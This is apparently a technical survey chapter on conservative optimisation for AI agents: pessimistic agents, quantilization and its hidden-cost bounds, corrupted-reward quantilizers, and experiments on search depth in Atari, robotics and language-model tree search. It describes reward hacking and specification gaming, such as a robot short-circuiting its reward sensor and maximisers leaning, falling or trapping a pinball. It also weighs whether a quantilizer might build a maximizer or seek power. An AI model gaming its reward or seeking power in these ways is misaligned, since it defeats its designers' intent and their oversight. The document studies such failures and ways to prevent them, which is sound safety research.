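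A limit on length can still be useful when a learned model predicts the future. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Universal Horizon Models* (2026) caps how far ahead its model predicts to keep training stable, and the method outperformed competing methods across 100 tasks.

### Pessimism about events that have never happened

The penalties described so far protect against errors in the evaluator or the model, but not against an objective that omits something. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealised agent that offers some protection against such omissions too. The agent has a large collection of possible world models and updates the probability of each as it learns. It selects the most probable models until their combined probability reaches β, then picks the plan with the highest worst-case reward across those models, with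 no depth limit. It can also hand a decision to a mentor, such as a human, and is more likely to do so when the mentor might earn much more reward than it would.

The main theorem concerns events that have never happened before. For any such event, the collection contains a model that makes the same predictions as the true model until the event occurs, then predicts zero reward forever. Past observations fit both models equally well. If β is high enough, the agent keeps this second model in its set, so the worst-case value of causing the event is zero. The agent then prefers any plan with a better worst case, or asks the mentor if there is none.

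The probability that the agent never causes the event for the first time is at least 1 − (1 − β)/w, where w is the probability it gave the twin at the start. If w is 0.001, a 99 per cent guarantee requires a β of 0.99999. The designers do not have to think of the event in advance. A delivery robot of this kind would probably avoid being the first to drive across a flower bed, even though its objective is based only on parcels and speed.

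The agent can learn to outperform its mentor. In one example, the mentor chooses between heads and tails at random, although heads gives twice the reward, and the agent learns to choose heads more than half the time. In general, the agent eventually performs at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it asks for help falls towards zero.

The agent avoids good novelties as well as bad ones, because each has a twin. Cohen and Hutter mention earlier experiments by Gaskett in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good. Their agent would need far too much computation to build in its general form, and its performance guarantee holds only in the limit of unlimited time. The protection also depends on what has happened before. If the mentor has already driven the robot across a flower bed and the reward did not fall, the theorem no longer guarantees that the robot will go around.

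## Choosing at random among good plans: quantilization

Cohen and Hutter's theorem covers only harm that has never happened. Quantilization, or choosing at random among good plans, also limits harm that people ordinarily cause only rarely, such as driving across a flower bed. Jessica Taylor of the AI safety group Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed the method in 2015. It mainly protects against objectives that omit something, but it also helps when an evaluator badly overrates a few unusual plans.

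### How a quantilizer works

A quantilizer needs a *base distribution*, which gives the probability of each action in behaviour that people trust. MIRI's *New paper*, an announcement of Taylor's work, suggests weighting actions by how likely a human is to perform them. The agent ranks the actions by estimated utility, keeps the best-scoring fraction q of the distribution, and samples from that fraction in proportion to the original probabilities. With q = 1 it imitates people, and as q approaches zero it picks the highest-scoring action that people ever take.

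Suppose a delivery robot can take five routes that human drivers also use. One route crosses a flower bed, and the robot scores it 8 when it is really worth 4. The other four scores are accurate.

| Route | How often people take it | Score | Chance with q = 0.2 | Chance with q = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main road | 50% | 3 | 0% | 0% |
| Side street | 30% | 4 | 0% | 0% |
| Back lane | 15% | 5 | 75% | 0% |
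| Footpath | 4% | 6 | 20% | 80% |
| Flower bed | 1% | 8 | 5% | 20% |

A robot that maximises its score always crosses the flower bed and gets a true value of 4. Human drivers average 3.73. With q = 0.2, the quantilizer averages 5.15, because it mostly takes good routes that people use fairly often.

### The limit on hidden costs

Let c(a) be the *hidden cost* of action a, meaning the amount by which its score exceeds its true value, and suppose it is never negative. If P(a) is the base probability of an action, the quantilizer takes it with a probability Q(a) of at most P(a)/q, because it discards the low-scoring actions and scales up the rest by 1/q. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

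Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ P(a)c(a)

The expected hidden harm is therefore at most 1/q times the expected harm under the base distribution. If one base action in 10,000 is disastrous and q = 0.01, the risk of disaster is at most 1 per cent.

Quantilization doesn't require knowing which actions are bad. Demski and Garrabrant compare it to picking an apple at random from a large heap containing one rotten apple. A quantilizer needs only a limit on the average error across ordinary behaviour, whereas a pessimistic agent needs information about where its estimates are unreliable.

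Taylor also proved that no other strategy with the same limit achieves a higher average score. A strategy that took some action a with probability above P(a)/q would break the limit if all the hidden cost belonged to that action, so P(a)/q is the maximum probability for each action. A quantilizer gets the best average score under that restriction because it gives the top-scoring action its maximum probability, then the next, and so on until the probabilities add up to one.

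Demski and Garrabrant warn that lowering q will seem to improve performance until the agent fails, possibly suddenly. In the route example, lowering q from 0.05 to 0.02 raises the average score from 6.4 to 7.0 but reduces the average true value from 5.6 to 5.0, so an agent that saw only the scores would keep lowering q.

The designer can prevent this by fixing q in advance. If the average hidden harm from ordinary behaviour is at most c and the acceptable harm is r, q should be c/r. But c is hard to measure when the harm is rare. To be 95 per cent confident that fewer than one ordinary action in 10,000 is disastrous, someone would have to check about 30,000 of them, find no disasters, and be able to recognise a disaster on sight.

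### Quantilizing over many steps

The limit of 1/q applies to each random draw. If an agent quantilizes each of T steps separately, every step can multiply the probability of a harmful sequence by 1/q, so the limit for the whole sequence weakens to q^(−T). With q = 0.1 and three steps, that limit is 1,000.

For example, suppose people who fiddle with a keypad press digits at random, so their chance of entering a particular six-digit code is one in a million. If the evaluator rates the right digit slightly above the others each time, an agent that quantilizes each press separately with q = 0.1 is certain to enter the code, even though each press is ordinary. An agent that quantilizes the whole sequence at once with the same q has at most a 1 in 100,000 chance of entering it.

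The number of draws therefore matters more than the planning depth. For a twenty-step task and q = 0.1, the limits are:

| How the agent plans | Number of draws | Largest multiple of the base's hidden cost |
|---|---|---|
| One twenty-step plan | 1 | 10 |
| Four five-step plans in a row | 4 | 10,000 |
| A new draw at every step | 20 | 10²⁰ |

Shorter plans weaken the guarantee because the agent draws more often. An agent that replans after every action has the same problem however far it looks ahead. Keeping the limit at 10 with twenty separate draws would require a q of about 0.89 at each step, which is close to imitation. The agent could instead draw a complete policy at the start and respond to events without drawing again.

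Separate draws are safer when hidden costs add up. If the robot picks a route each morning and the damage on one day has no effect on the next, the limit of 1/q on each day's damage also applies to the total. A variant for longer tasks assumes that the hidden cost is a sum of penalties for the states the agent visits. It limits how much more often the agent can visit any state than the base policy would, and computing such a policy is not much harder than ordinary optimisation. Neither approach protects against harm that arises only from a combination of steps, like entering the code.

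Drawing whole plans at random requires a reliable probability distribution over plans. Developers can record thousands of single steps, but most twenty-step plans would appear once in the records or not at all. They could train a model to predict each step and multiply the probabilities. But if each step's probability can be up to 10 per cent too high, the probability of a twenty-step plan can be too high by a factor of 6.7.

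### Setting q from the evaluator's reliability

*Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* (Gillen, 2023) proposes calculating q from a test of the evaluator. The evaluator gives a probability distribution over each plan's true value. Developers test it on ordinary behaviour held out of its training, which gives an upper limit on its average error there. By the same reasoning as before, the average error on the plans the agent selects is at most about 1/q times as large. The agent then chooses the sampling distribution with the best worst-case value, given that limit.

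Under this proposal, an agent with unreliable estimates selects less strongly among plans, but it doesn't have to plan less far ahead. As the evaluator improves, q falls and the agent selects more strongly. The best distribution over plans is often a quantilizer, but sometimes the best distribution excludes the highest-scoring plans because their estimates are too uncertain.

One reader objected that people will always be tempted to let the agent optimise a little more, and notice only afterwards that they have crossed a threshold. Gillen agreed, but thought a calculated q would be slightly less tempting to change than one set by hand. That seems right if the test covers the kinds of harm that matter.

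Readers also disputed Gillen's treatment of planning. Gillen suggests building a plan one action at a time, with each action's probability adjusted for the actions already chosen. Done exactly, this is the same as quantilizing once over whole plans. The first action a should have the probability

P(a) × s(a) / q

where s(a) is the share of people's plans beginning with a that are good enough to reach the top fraction. If half of all plans begin with a and 4 per cent of those are among the best 10 per cent overall, the agent should choose a 20 per cent of the time.

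A critic replied that exact adjustments of this kind are rarely available, and that without them likely actions can again add up to a very unlikely plan. Gillen accepted that the final distribution might be hard to split into steps and hoped that approximations would do little harm, but had not yet worked on this. For long plans, the critic's argument is stronger than Gillen's, because the agent has to estimate s(a) at every step and the errors multiply.

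For moderate values of q, the agent can avoid the problem simply by drawing complete plans from the base distribution and keeping the first that scores above the threshold. This takes 1/q attempts on average, which is 100 plans for q = 0.01 but a million for q = 0.000001.

### Taking the best of several samples

A common method with language models is to generate n answers, score them with a reward model and return the best. The method can return an answer only if it is among the n samples, and the chance of that is at most n times the answer's base probability. The expected hidden cost is therefore at most n times that of the base distribution, the same bound as for a quantilizer with q = 1/n.

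Under that limit, a quantilizer scores higher than the best of ten samples, as Taylor's theorem about quantilizers implies. On average, the best of ten scores higher than about 91 per cent of the base distribution, while a quantilizer with q = 0.1 scores higher than 95 per cent. But the quantilizer needs more than ten samples to find out where the top tenth begins.

The guarantee weakens as n grows, so generating more answers can make the result worse. A developer could generate 1,000 answers and pick at random from the top ten instead of taking the top one. This approximates a quantilizer with q = 0.01 and lowers the limit from 1,000 to about 100.

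*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) addresses the same problem with pessimism. It notes that choosing the highest-scoring of n answers can fail when the reward model is accurate only on typical answers, so it subtracts a penalty from the scores of atypical ones. A large enough penalty can rule out a bad answer, while a quantilizer only makes it less likely.

### Corrupted rewards

The examples so far assume a base distribution of human behaviour. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies a quantilizer that doesn't rely on human behaviour, in a setting where the rewards an agent observes are wrong in some states. For instance, a house robot might find that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading.

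They proved that no agent can do well if any reward might be wrong in any way, because the shower might then be the only place with an accurate reading. Even when few states are corrupt and good states are common, a Bayesian agent that tries to allow for the corruption can still do almost as badly as possible, because it settles on a state with a particular observed reward, and that state may be corrupt.

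Their quantilizer visits every state, picks one at random from those with an observed reward above a threshold, and stays there. Suppose a fraction x of the states is corrupt, rewards run from 0 to 1, and at least half the states are worth 0.5 or more, at least a tenth 0.9 or more, and so on. With a threshold of 1 − √x, the agent's average loss is at most

1 − (1 − √x)²

If x = 0.001, the threshold is about 0.97, and at least 3.2 per cent of states pass it. At most 0.1 per cent are corrupt, so the agent picks a corrupt one no more than about 3 per cent of the time. Its average loss is at most 0.06.

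Everitt and colleagues tested this in a small grid with one, two or four goal tiles worth 0.9 and one corrupt tile that appeared to be worth 1 but was worth nothing. They compared the quantilizer with Q-learning, a standard learning algorithm that usually takes the action with the highest estimated value, and with a softmax version that chooses more randomly. The table gives the average true reward over 100 runs of a million steps each.

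| Agent | One goal tile | Two goal tiles | Four goal tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Softmax Q-learning | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Quantilizer, threshold 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Quantilizer, threshold 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Quantilizer, threshold 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.77 |

The quantilizer did much better when there were several goal tiles. Its results varied widely between runs because it stays wherever it ends up. With one goal tile, choosing between the goal tile and the corrupt tile with equal probability would have earned 0.45, and all three quantilizers earned less. The softmax agent's ordinary randomness was not enough to keep it off the corrupt tile, where it still spent most of its time.

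This method does not extend easily to whole plans. If there are many ways to reach the shower, most of the highest-scoring plans may lead there, so a random choice among them would usually lead to the same fault. A human base distribution would help only if people's plans seldom exploited the sensor. Everitt and colleagues instead require the candidate plans to collect their rewards from separate sets of states, but they say this version is unsuitable for practical use.

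### When a quantilizer has the best guarantee

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) compares quantilization with imitating people and with maximising the score. It assumes that human demonstrations have an average hidden cost of at most k and that the agent tries to maximise the true value it can guarantee.

If actions can be much worse than their scores but never better, a quantilizer guarantees at least its average score minus k/q. With the right q, no method has a better guarantee, but the right q may be 1, which is imitation. In the route example, lowering q from 1 to 0.2 raises the average score from 3.77 to 5.35 but increases the amount subtracted from k to 5k, so the quantilizer's guarantee is better than the imitator's only if k is below about 0.4.

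If actions can be much better than their scores but only slightly worse, the best guarantee comes from either maximising or imitating, never from anything in between.

If an action's unscored effects can be either very good or very bad, only imitating people comes with a guarantee. Suppose half of people's actions do 100 units of unscored good and the other half do 100 units of unscored harm. The average hidden cost is zero, but a quantilizer with q = 0.5 might select only the harmful half. This is a serious limit of quantilization for actions with large and unpredictable long-term effects.

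Carey also shows that maximising a weighted sum of the score and similarity to human behaviour is no substitute for quantilization, because such an agent usually settles on a single action. When actions vary continuously, people take any exact action with probability zero, so their behaviour puts no limit on the hidden harm of the one the agent picks.

Carey then tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks, each with a misleading score:

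- In Mountain Car, the car had to reach a finish line quickly, but its score was how far right it was. An agent that maximised the score stayed on the right-hand hill.
- In Hopper, a simulated robot had to move forward without falling, but its score was how far it leaned forward. The maximiser leaned and fell over.
- In Video Pinball, the score was the normal one, but Carey counted it as cheating to trap the ball between two bumpers. The maximiser trapped it.

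The quantilizers learned by imitating the highest-scoring recordings of people playing. Each recording was a complete episode, so they were in effect quantilizing over whole plans. They got better true results than the maximiser on all three tasks, but they clearly beat ordinary imitation only on Hopper with q = 0.01, where the quantilizer learned from about 38 of 3,835 recordings. On the other two tasks they did somewhat worse than imitation.

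The results do not match the theory closely. The guarantee covered only Pinball, the one task in which the true value could never exceed the score, yet quantilization did best on Hopper. Carey points out that the guarantee applies to exact sampling from a known distribution, while these agents learned an approximation from limited recordings. The Hopper scores may also have been a good guide to true value among the human recordings, even though they failed under full optimisation. With three tasks and five training runs for each agent, the results are weak evidence that quantilization improves on imitation, and better evidence that it avoids the worst results of maximising.

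Carey also notes that other researchers had independently arrived at quantilization for planning with a learned world model. A plan's score is then the reward the model predicts, so an error in the model has the same effect as an error in the objective. Random selection can help if the model is accurate for ordinary plans and wrong mainly about unusual ones.

Training a quantilizer for complex tasks is still difficult. *Quantilization*, a reference page on the AI discussion site LessWrong, describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. A reply to a reader in the newsletter of the research organisation Forethought lists how to train one as an open problem. One difficulty is that a very accurate model of a person may predict a single action almost with certainty, which leaves the quantilizer nothing to choose from.

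### Is a quantilizer just a limited maximizer?

Some critics argue that a quantilizer is equivalent to a maximizer limited to short strategies. Suppose strategies are computer programs, and the base distribution gives each n-bit program a probability of about 2⁻ⁿ, so shorter programs are more likely. A quantilizer with q = 2⁻ⁿ then always picks a program that scores at least as well as the best n-bit one.

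The equivalence also holds in the other direction. A maximizer can generate a fixed list of random strategies and specify one by its position. It must search about 2ⁿ of them to find one in the top 2⁻ⁿ, and a position on a list of that length takes about n bits. A quantilizer with q = 0.001 should therefore score about as well as a maximizer limited to ten bits plus a fixed allowance.

That argument is about scores, but the case for quantilization depends on harms that the scores leave out. The limited maximizer always runs the same program, even if that program is disastrous. If people would run it only once in 10,000 times, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 runs it at most 1 per cent of the time. The critics are right about a base distribution that only favours short programs, because short programs are not necessarily safe.

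### What a quantilizer might build

Demski and Garrabrant also object that a quantilizer has no special reason to remain one when it improves itself or builds other agents. Building a maximizer could be an excellent way to score highly. MIRI answers that a quantilizer will rarely do this if the base distribution assigns it a low probability.

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) includes quantilization among the decision rules that tend to seek power, and the same answer applies. A quantilizer can seek power at most 1/q times as often as the base distribution does, so the danger depends on how common power-seeking is among the people or agents it imitates.

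This answer is fairly convincing for a single decision but much less so for a long series of them. If people would build a maximizer in one decision out of a million, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 might do so in one out of 10,000. Over 10,000 decisions, the chance of building at least one maximizer could reach 63 per cent. How often people would build one also depends on their job. Couriers almost never write optimisation software, but programmers do so routinely, so imitating programmers would give a quantilizer little protection.

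## Experiments with reinforcement learning agents

The theorems do not show how often search does harm in practice. Several research groups have measured this by varying how far an agent looks ahead or how much it relies on its simulations. Some gave the agent an exact simulator, so that only the evaluator could be wrong, while others had it learn a world model, so that both the model and the evaluator could be wrong. None of these experiments tests an incomplete objective.

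### Search that made trained Atari agents worse

Hallak and colleagues started with publicly available Rainbow agents that had trained on 50 million frames of Atari games and played at a superhuman level. These agents normally take the action with the highest estimated value, without any search. The researchers gave them an exact simulator and made them try every possible sequence of one to four actions, scoring the final states with the agents' own evaluator. Each action lasts four frames, so even the deepest search covered only about a quarter of a second of play.

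In many games, search lowered the score, sometimes to the level of random play. The largest drop came at depth one, and the most affected game was Frostbite, which has 18 possible actions. Looking too far ahead does not by itself explain this pattern, because the loss should then have grown with each step. Cutting the depth from four to one would probably have made the scores worse.

In the Breakout example, search makes the agent move away from a falling ball. The agent is about to lose, so the evaluator correctly gives a low value to the state after the usual move. The other moves look better only because the evaluator overestimates the value of the unfamiliar states that follow them.

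Mistakes of this kind were common. With one step of search, the agent chose the same action as it did without search in only 18 per cent of states in Breakout and 1.96 per cent in Frostbite. Random choices would have matched more often, in about 25 and 6 per cent of states. The search therefore led the agent away from its usual action, as the optimizer's curse predicts when the familiar branch has the smallest errors.

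Hallak and colleagues give two reasons why depth one was the worst. The highest of many scores varies less than the highest of a few, and a deeper search relies more on exact rewards and less on the evaluator, as in the h-step bound. A calculation with their model suggests that these reasons don't fully explain the result. It assumes four actions, a discount factor of 0.99, and evaluator errors with a standard deviation of 1 after the usual action and 1.5 after any other. The amount by which the search overrates unfamiliar branches, relative to the familiar one, then grows from about 1.3 at depth one to 1.7 at depth four. But the model also assumes that the rewards along the way don't help distinguish good branches from bad ones. In the real games they probably did, because the agent sometimes scores a point within four steps.

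### Correcting the search and training with it

The correction that Hallak and colleagues propose deducts a penalty from every branch except the one that begins with the agent's usual action. For a search of depth d with A actions, the penalty is γᵈ times

√(ln A) × [δₑ√d − δₒ√(d − 1)] − (δₑ − δₒ)/√8

Here δₒ is the Bellman error of the usual action in the current state, and δₑ is the average Bellman error of the other actions. The search already computes both numbers. With four actions, a depth of two, δₒ = 1 and δₑ = 1.5, the penalty is about 1.1. The penalty is a form of pessimism and leaves the planning depth unchanged.

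With the correction, scores rose steadily with depth. They already exceeded the scores without search at depth one and had often more than doubled by depth four. In the game BeamRider, they rose about fivefold.

Hallak and colleagues also multiplied the penalty by a constant, which they chose by trying several values. This tuning makes the improvement at depth one less impressive, because a constant of zero gives ordinary search and a very large one gives the agent without search, so a well-tuned agent should rarely do worse than either. Tuning alone cannot explain the larger gains at greater depths, where the corrected search beat both ordinary search and the agent without search, except in Asteroids, where ordinary search did as well.

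An agent can also avoid the mismatch by searching during training, because its evaluator then learns from the states that search leads to. Hallak and colleagues trained new agents of a simpler type, DQN, for two days each on the same hardware. The table compares their scores with those of a Rainbow agent that had no simulator and trained for a similar time.

| Game | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Depth 4 | Rainbow, no search |
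|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroids | 2,093 | 2,613 | 4,794 | 17,929 | 1,594 |
| Breakout | 385 | 581 | 420 | 620 | 327 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 1,644 | 2,923 | 3,498 | 4,021 | 3,600 |
| Space Invaders | 675 | 1,602 | 2,132 | 2,550 | 2,162 |
| Video Pinball | 229,129 | 244,052 | 442,347 | 345,742 | 641,235 |

Depth four gave the best result in four of the five games, although scores dipped at depth three in Breakout and at depth four in Video Pinball. The agents that searched deepest were so slow that they processed only about a million frames in two days, compared with about 30 million for an agent without search, but they still scored higher in most games. How far an agent can safely search therefore depends heavily on whether its evaluator has learned from the kind of states the search will reach.

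### Trusting a learned model only where it is accurate

An agent that has to learn its world model could be right to plan far ahead in some states but not in others. In *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2019) let the agent work out how far to plan from each state. The agent uses this planning to train its evaluator, not to pick actions. After each real step, it simulates up to five more, adds up the rewards and uses the evaluator to estimate the rewards after that. It then moves its value estimate towards the total, which speeds up learning if the model is accurate.

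To decide how many simulated steps to trust, the agent learns a second function, E(s, h), which predicts how much model error will build up over h steps from state s. It learns this by comparing the model's predictions with what really happened next. It then averages the totals for every length from zero to five steps, with weights proportional to

exp(−E(s, h)/τ)

where τ sets how quickly the weight falls as the expected error rises. Xiao and colleagues mostly used τ = 0.01, at which a predicted error of 0.02 reduces the weight to about 14 per cent of that for an error-free path.

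The method was tested in a maze of four rooms, with a model that was exact in three rooms and predicted random positions in the fourth. An agent that always simulated five steps failed to learn the task. The adaptive agent learned it faster than an agent with no model, and it almost entirely stopped using simulated steps in the faulty room. It also beat agents that always simulated one step or three, so setting a lower limit for the whole maze did not work as well as adapting the limit.

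The method did less well when the agent was still learning its model. In simulated control tasks of this kind, the adaptive version was no better than the alternatives, because E could not keep up with the model's changing errors. It improved on them only after Xiao and colleagues trained the model on just the half of each batch with the smallest predicted errors.

More data cannot fix a model that is too simple for its environment. Abbas, Sokota and colleagues (2020) studied this problem in *Selective Dyna-Style Planning Under Limited Model Capacity*, using Acrobot, a task in which a two-part arm has to swing its tip upwards. They tested models ranging from 128 hidden units down to 4. Simulated steps could speed up learning with the two larger models but badly harmed it with the two smaller ones.

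Their solution was a model that predicts a variance σ² along with each outcome μ. If the real outcome is y, training minimises

(y − μ)²/(2σ²) + ½ ln σ²

The first part favors a high variance where the model is often wrong, and the second discourages it elsewhere. The agent then gives less weight to simulated paths with a high total variance. With this change, even the agent with the four-unit model learned faster than one without a model, averaged over 30 runs.

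Abbas and colleagues also tried using disagreement between several models as the warning sign. This worked about as well early in training, but performance consistently collapsed later, probably because the models were making similar wrong predictions by then. Buckman and colleagues had warned about the same weakness in offline learning.

*Bounding-Box Inference for Error-Aware Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Talvitie, Shao and colleagues, 2024) provides a more direct test of simply planning fewer steps ahead. In its task, Go-Right, an agent walks ten steps along a corridor, losing a point for each step, to try for a prize at the end. Whether it wins depends on a light that follows a regular pattern, but predicting the light's next setting requires the last two. The agent's model has only the current setting, so it predicts an average of the possible outcomes and effectively never predicts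 a win.

With a planning limit of five steps, the agent never learned to walk to the prize. Cutting the limit to two steps, only one of them simulated, helped slightly, but the agent still failed. Shortening the limit does little to help when the model is wrong about the critical step.

The variance method of Abbas and colleagues prevented the failure but brought no benefit, because the agent hardly used its model at all. The light is hard to predict throughout the corridor, even where it has no effect on the reward. Talvitie and colleagues got better results by simulating 40 possible futures and measuring how much the total reward varied. But when they increased the number of lights that signal a win from two to ten, the model's probability of a win was only 1 in 59,049. The simulated futures almost never included a win, so their total reward varied little and they looked reliable. The agent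 did worse than it did without a model.

*Bounding-box inference* calculates the highest and lowest value each variable could take at every step, instead of using random samples. The agent uses these bounds to work out a range for the total reward, and gives a simulated path less weight if the range is wide. With hand-written models, this worked equally well with two lights and with ten.

The method's main weakness is that its ranges are often too wide, especially with neural networks, where the excess width grows with each layer. As a result, the agent makes too little use of a good model. In Acrobot, the method did about as well as learning without a model, and it helped more clearly when Talvitie and colleagues added an irrelevant random variable. These are small tasks, and all three studies limit how much simulated experience goes into training, so they are only indirect evidence about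 how far ahead an agent should look before it acts.

### Searching deeper where the evaluator is poor

If the simulator is exact, the h-step bound supports searching deeper where the evaluator is poor. Rosenberg and colleagues built a method that does this and speeds up policy iteration, in which an agent repeatedly evaluates its current policy and then uses lookahead to improve it.

They explain the idea with a row of states with a reward only at the far end. With one-step lookahead, each round of improvement corrects the policy in only one more state. Looking h steps ahead everywhere corrects h states per round, but most of the computation is wasted because nothing changes in the other states. The agent can progress equally fast by looking further ahead only from the few states to be corrected next. Suppose a one-step search takes 2 units of computation and each further step doubles that.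 With 100 states and a depth of eight, a round of this selective search takes 708 units, compared with 25,600 for searching to full depth everywhere.

In a real problem, the agent does not know which states are next in line. Rosenberg and colleagues estimate this from the distance between each state's current value and a rough estimate of its best achievable value, and they search deepest where that distance is largest. In a maze of 30 by 30 squares, one version of the method, whatever its settings, needed about as few simulator calls as the best fixed depth, and another version sometimes needed fewer. They also trained agents on four Atari games. The adaptive agent outperformed every agent with a fixed depth from zero to three on two games and matched the best of them on the other two.

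This distance is only as accurate as the estimate of the best achievable value, and it does not measure uncertainty. In the Atari tests, that estimate came from an agent trained for only a million steps, so its errors could send the search to the wrong states. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that with a learned model, the chosen depth could reflect how much the agent trusts the model relative to the evaluator, which is the same comparison that the error bounds lead to.

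Pfaffmann, Klusch and Steinmetz (2025), in *HyPlan*, use the evaluator's uncertainty itself. Their system controls the speed of a simulated self-driving car near pedestrians. It keeps an upper estimate U and a lower estimate L of the value of each situation, and stops exploring a path once the two are close together. U comes from a trained evaluator, called the critic, and the lower estimate is

L = (1 − φ)L₀ + φU

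where L₀ is a cautious estimate that allows for a collision, and φ is the critic's confidence, between 0 and 1. The difference between the two estimates is then (1 − φ)(U − L₀). A confidence of 0.9 reduces it to a tenth, so the planner soon stops, whereas with low confidence it keeps looking further ahead.

To measure confidence, the system runs the critic ten times with different parts of the network switched off and checks how much the outputs vary. It then calibrates the result against the critic's actual errors on a separate set of scenes. Pfaffmann and colleagues compared HyPlan with three other planners on a collection of about 23,000 traffic scenes, using half of them for testing.

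| Planner | Average depth | Crashes | Near misses | Time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IS-DESPOTp | 9.29 | 18.4% | 18.9% | 251 ms |
| HyLEAP | 6.46 | 13.3% | 13.4% | 226 ms |
| LEADER | 9.47 | 12.6% | 16.7% | 267 ms |
| HyPlan | 2.21 | 12.4% | 8.0% | 161 ms |

HyPlan had the shallowest search and the fewest accidents, but the shallow search probably didn't make it safer, since its cars also drove more cautiously, taking about 20 seconds to reach their goal compared with about 17 for the other planners. Tests of different versions of HyPlan are more informative. The safest version had a calibrated critic and never stopped its search early, but it was the slowest. The version without calibration was the fastest and the least safe, because its overconfident critic cut the search short in the wrong places. Stopping early therefore saved time but reduced safety, and calibration kept that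 reduction small.

### How many planned steps a robot should carry out

Recent robot studies concern a different quantity, the number of planned movements a robot carries out before it plans again. A vision-language-action model is a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into a series of movements, often 50 at a time. The robot carries out some of them, then takes new images and plans again. In *VLA Knows Its Limits*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call the length of the whole series the *prediction horizon* and the number of steps carried out the *execution horizon*.

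The execution horizon differs from planning depth. These models produce movements directly, without simulating and scoring the results. A robot can also plan 50 steps but carry out only five, so that it checks its plan more often while still planning just as far ahead.

Wang and colleagues found that success usually rose and then fell as the robot carried out more of each 50-step plan before replanning. On LIBERO-10, a set of ten simulated tasks, the model π0.5 succeeded 91 per cent of the time when it carried out 10 steps and 69 per cent when it carried out all 50. The later movements rely on images that are out of date by the time the robot makes them. But when a real robot arm replanned after only five steps, it often hesitated or stalled because the first movements in each plan were very small. It made no progress in one of the three real tasks.

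Wang and colleagues describe this trade-off with a formula. Each switch to a new plan adds an error of δ, and the error within a plan grows as k × e × ln e, where e is the number of steps carried out before replanning. The total error is lowest at e = δ/k, so a robot should replan sooner if its plans go wrong faster. The formula depends on the assumed pattern of errors, and they use it only to show that a best value of e can exist.

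The paper's own method, AutoHorizon, chooses the number of steps, e, for each plan from the model's attention weights, which show how strongly each planned movement depends on the others. It succeeded 92.1 per cent of the time on LIBERO-10, compared with 91.9 per cent for the best fixed number of steps. That difference is too small to show that adapting e helps, although AutoHorizon saves the work of finding the best fixed number.

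A simpler rule did badly. The robot drew four plans from the model and stopped at the first step where they disagreed by more than a set threshold. On LIBERO-10, it succeeded only 69 to 79 per cent of the time, depending on the threshold. In a stapler-pressing task, it succeeded 40 per cent of the time with the strictest threshold and about 72 per cent with the others, compared with 75 per cent for AutoHorizon. Some of the failures may have occurred because the robot carried out the average of the four plans. If two plans go around an obstacle on different sides, their average may run into it.

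The timing of a new plan can matter as much as the number of steps between plans. In *Continue or Replan?*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a robot that replanned every 50 steps, and varied the length of its first plan to shift the later replanning times. Average success over 50 simulated tasks was 93.7 per cent with the best timing for each task and 82.5 per cent with the worst. This difference probably exaggerates the effect, because picking the best and worst of 50 noisy results for each task widens the gap. They also found that replanning every 20 steps was no better than every 50.

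They then trained a small additional network to decide when to replan. It makes its first decision after 15 steps and another every five steps after that, up to a maximum of 50. If pᵢ is the probability of continuing at decision i, the probability of stopping at decision k is

p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ₋₁ × (1 − pₖ)

If the robot had a 90 per cent chance of continuing each time, for example, it would carry out all 50 steps about 48 per cent of the time. The network learned by trial and error from whether whole tasks succeeded, and it received a higher reward for successes that needed fewer new plans.

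Average success rose from 89.9 to 93.9 per cent across the 50 simulated tasks. When a real robot had to hang a mug on a rack, its success rate rose from 44 to 84 per cent. In the simulated tasks, the number of plans per attempt increased only from 5.4 to 5.6, so most of the gain must have come from better timing, such as replanning just before a grasp.

Xu and colleagues compared their network with eight other strategies, including AutoHorizon and the disagreement threshold, and nearly all of them improved the robot's performance only slightly or made it worse. A threshold can't separate the disagreements that matter from those that don't. The plans may differ because two routes are equally good, in which case stopping achieves nothing, or they may all agree on a grasp that relies on an old image. The trained network can learn the difference from the results, but it needs practice, and Xu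 and colleagues collected 128 practice runs for the real robot.

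## Experiments with language models

A language model can also plan by search, with steps of written reasoning in place of game moves. The model writes several possible next steps, an evaluator scores them, and the program keeps the best and continues from there until it has a complete answer. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *When LLM Meets Tree Search* that each step leads to exactly one new state, the old text with the step added. As in chess, the errors therefore come from the evaluator and not from a faulty world model.

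The evaluator can be a *process reward model*, which scores each step, or an *outcome reward model*, which scores only finished answers. Some systems avoid training a separate evaluator by having the language model score its own work. According to Wei and colleagues, search works best when a program can check the final answer reliably, as in mathematics or code with tests. Gains of 10 to 40 per cent over a single answer are common in such tasks.

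### Comparing more candidates with a noisy scorer

*Beam search* of width k keeps k partial answers at a time. It generates k continuations of each, scores all k² and keeps the best k. In *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026) asked how wide the search should be when the scores are unreliable.

They assume that each score is the candidate's true quality plus a random error with standard deviation σ. One candidate is right, and its quality exceeds that of the n − 1 wrong ones by Δ. By the optimizer's curse, the best wrong score is too high by about σ√(2 ln(n − 1)) on average. Setting this equal to Δ gives the largest useful number of candidates:

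1 + exp(Δ²/2σ²)

This limit is very sensitive to the scorer's quality. The table also shows how often the right candidate gets the top score when the pool is at its limit, rounded down to a whole number.

| Δ/σ | Predicted largest pool | Top score is right | Random pick is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6 | 76% | 50% |
| 2 | 8.4 | 71% | 12.5% |
| 3 | 91 | 69% | 1.1% |

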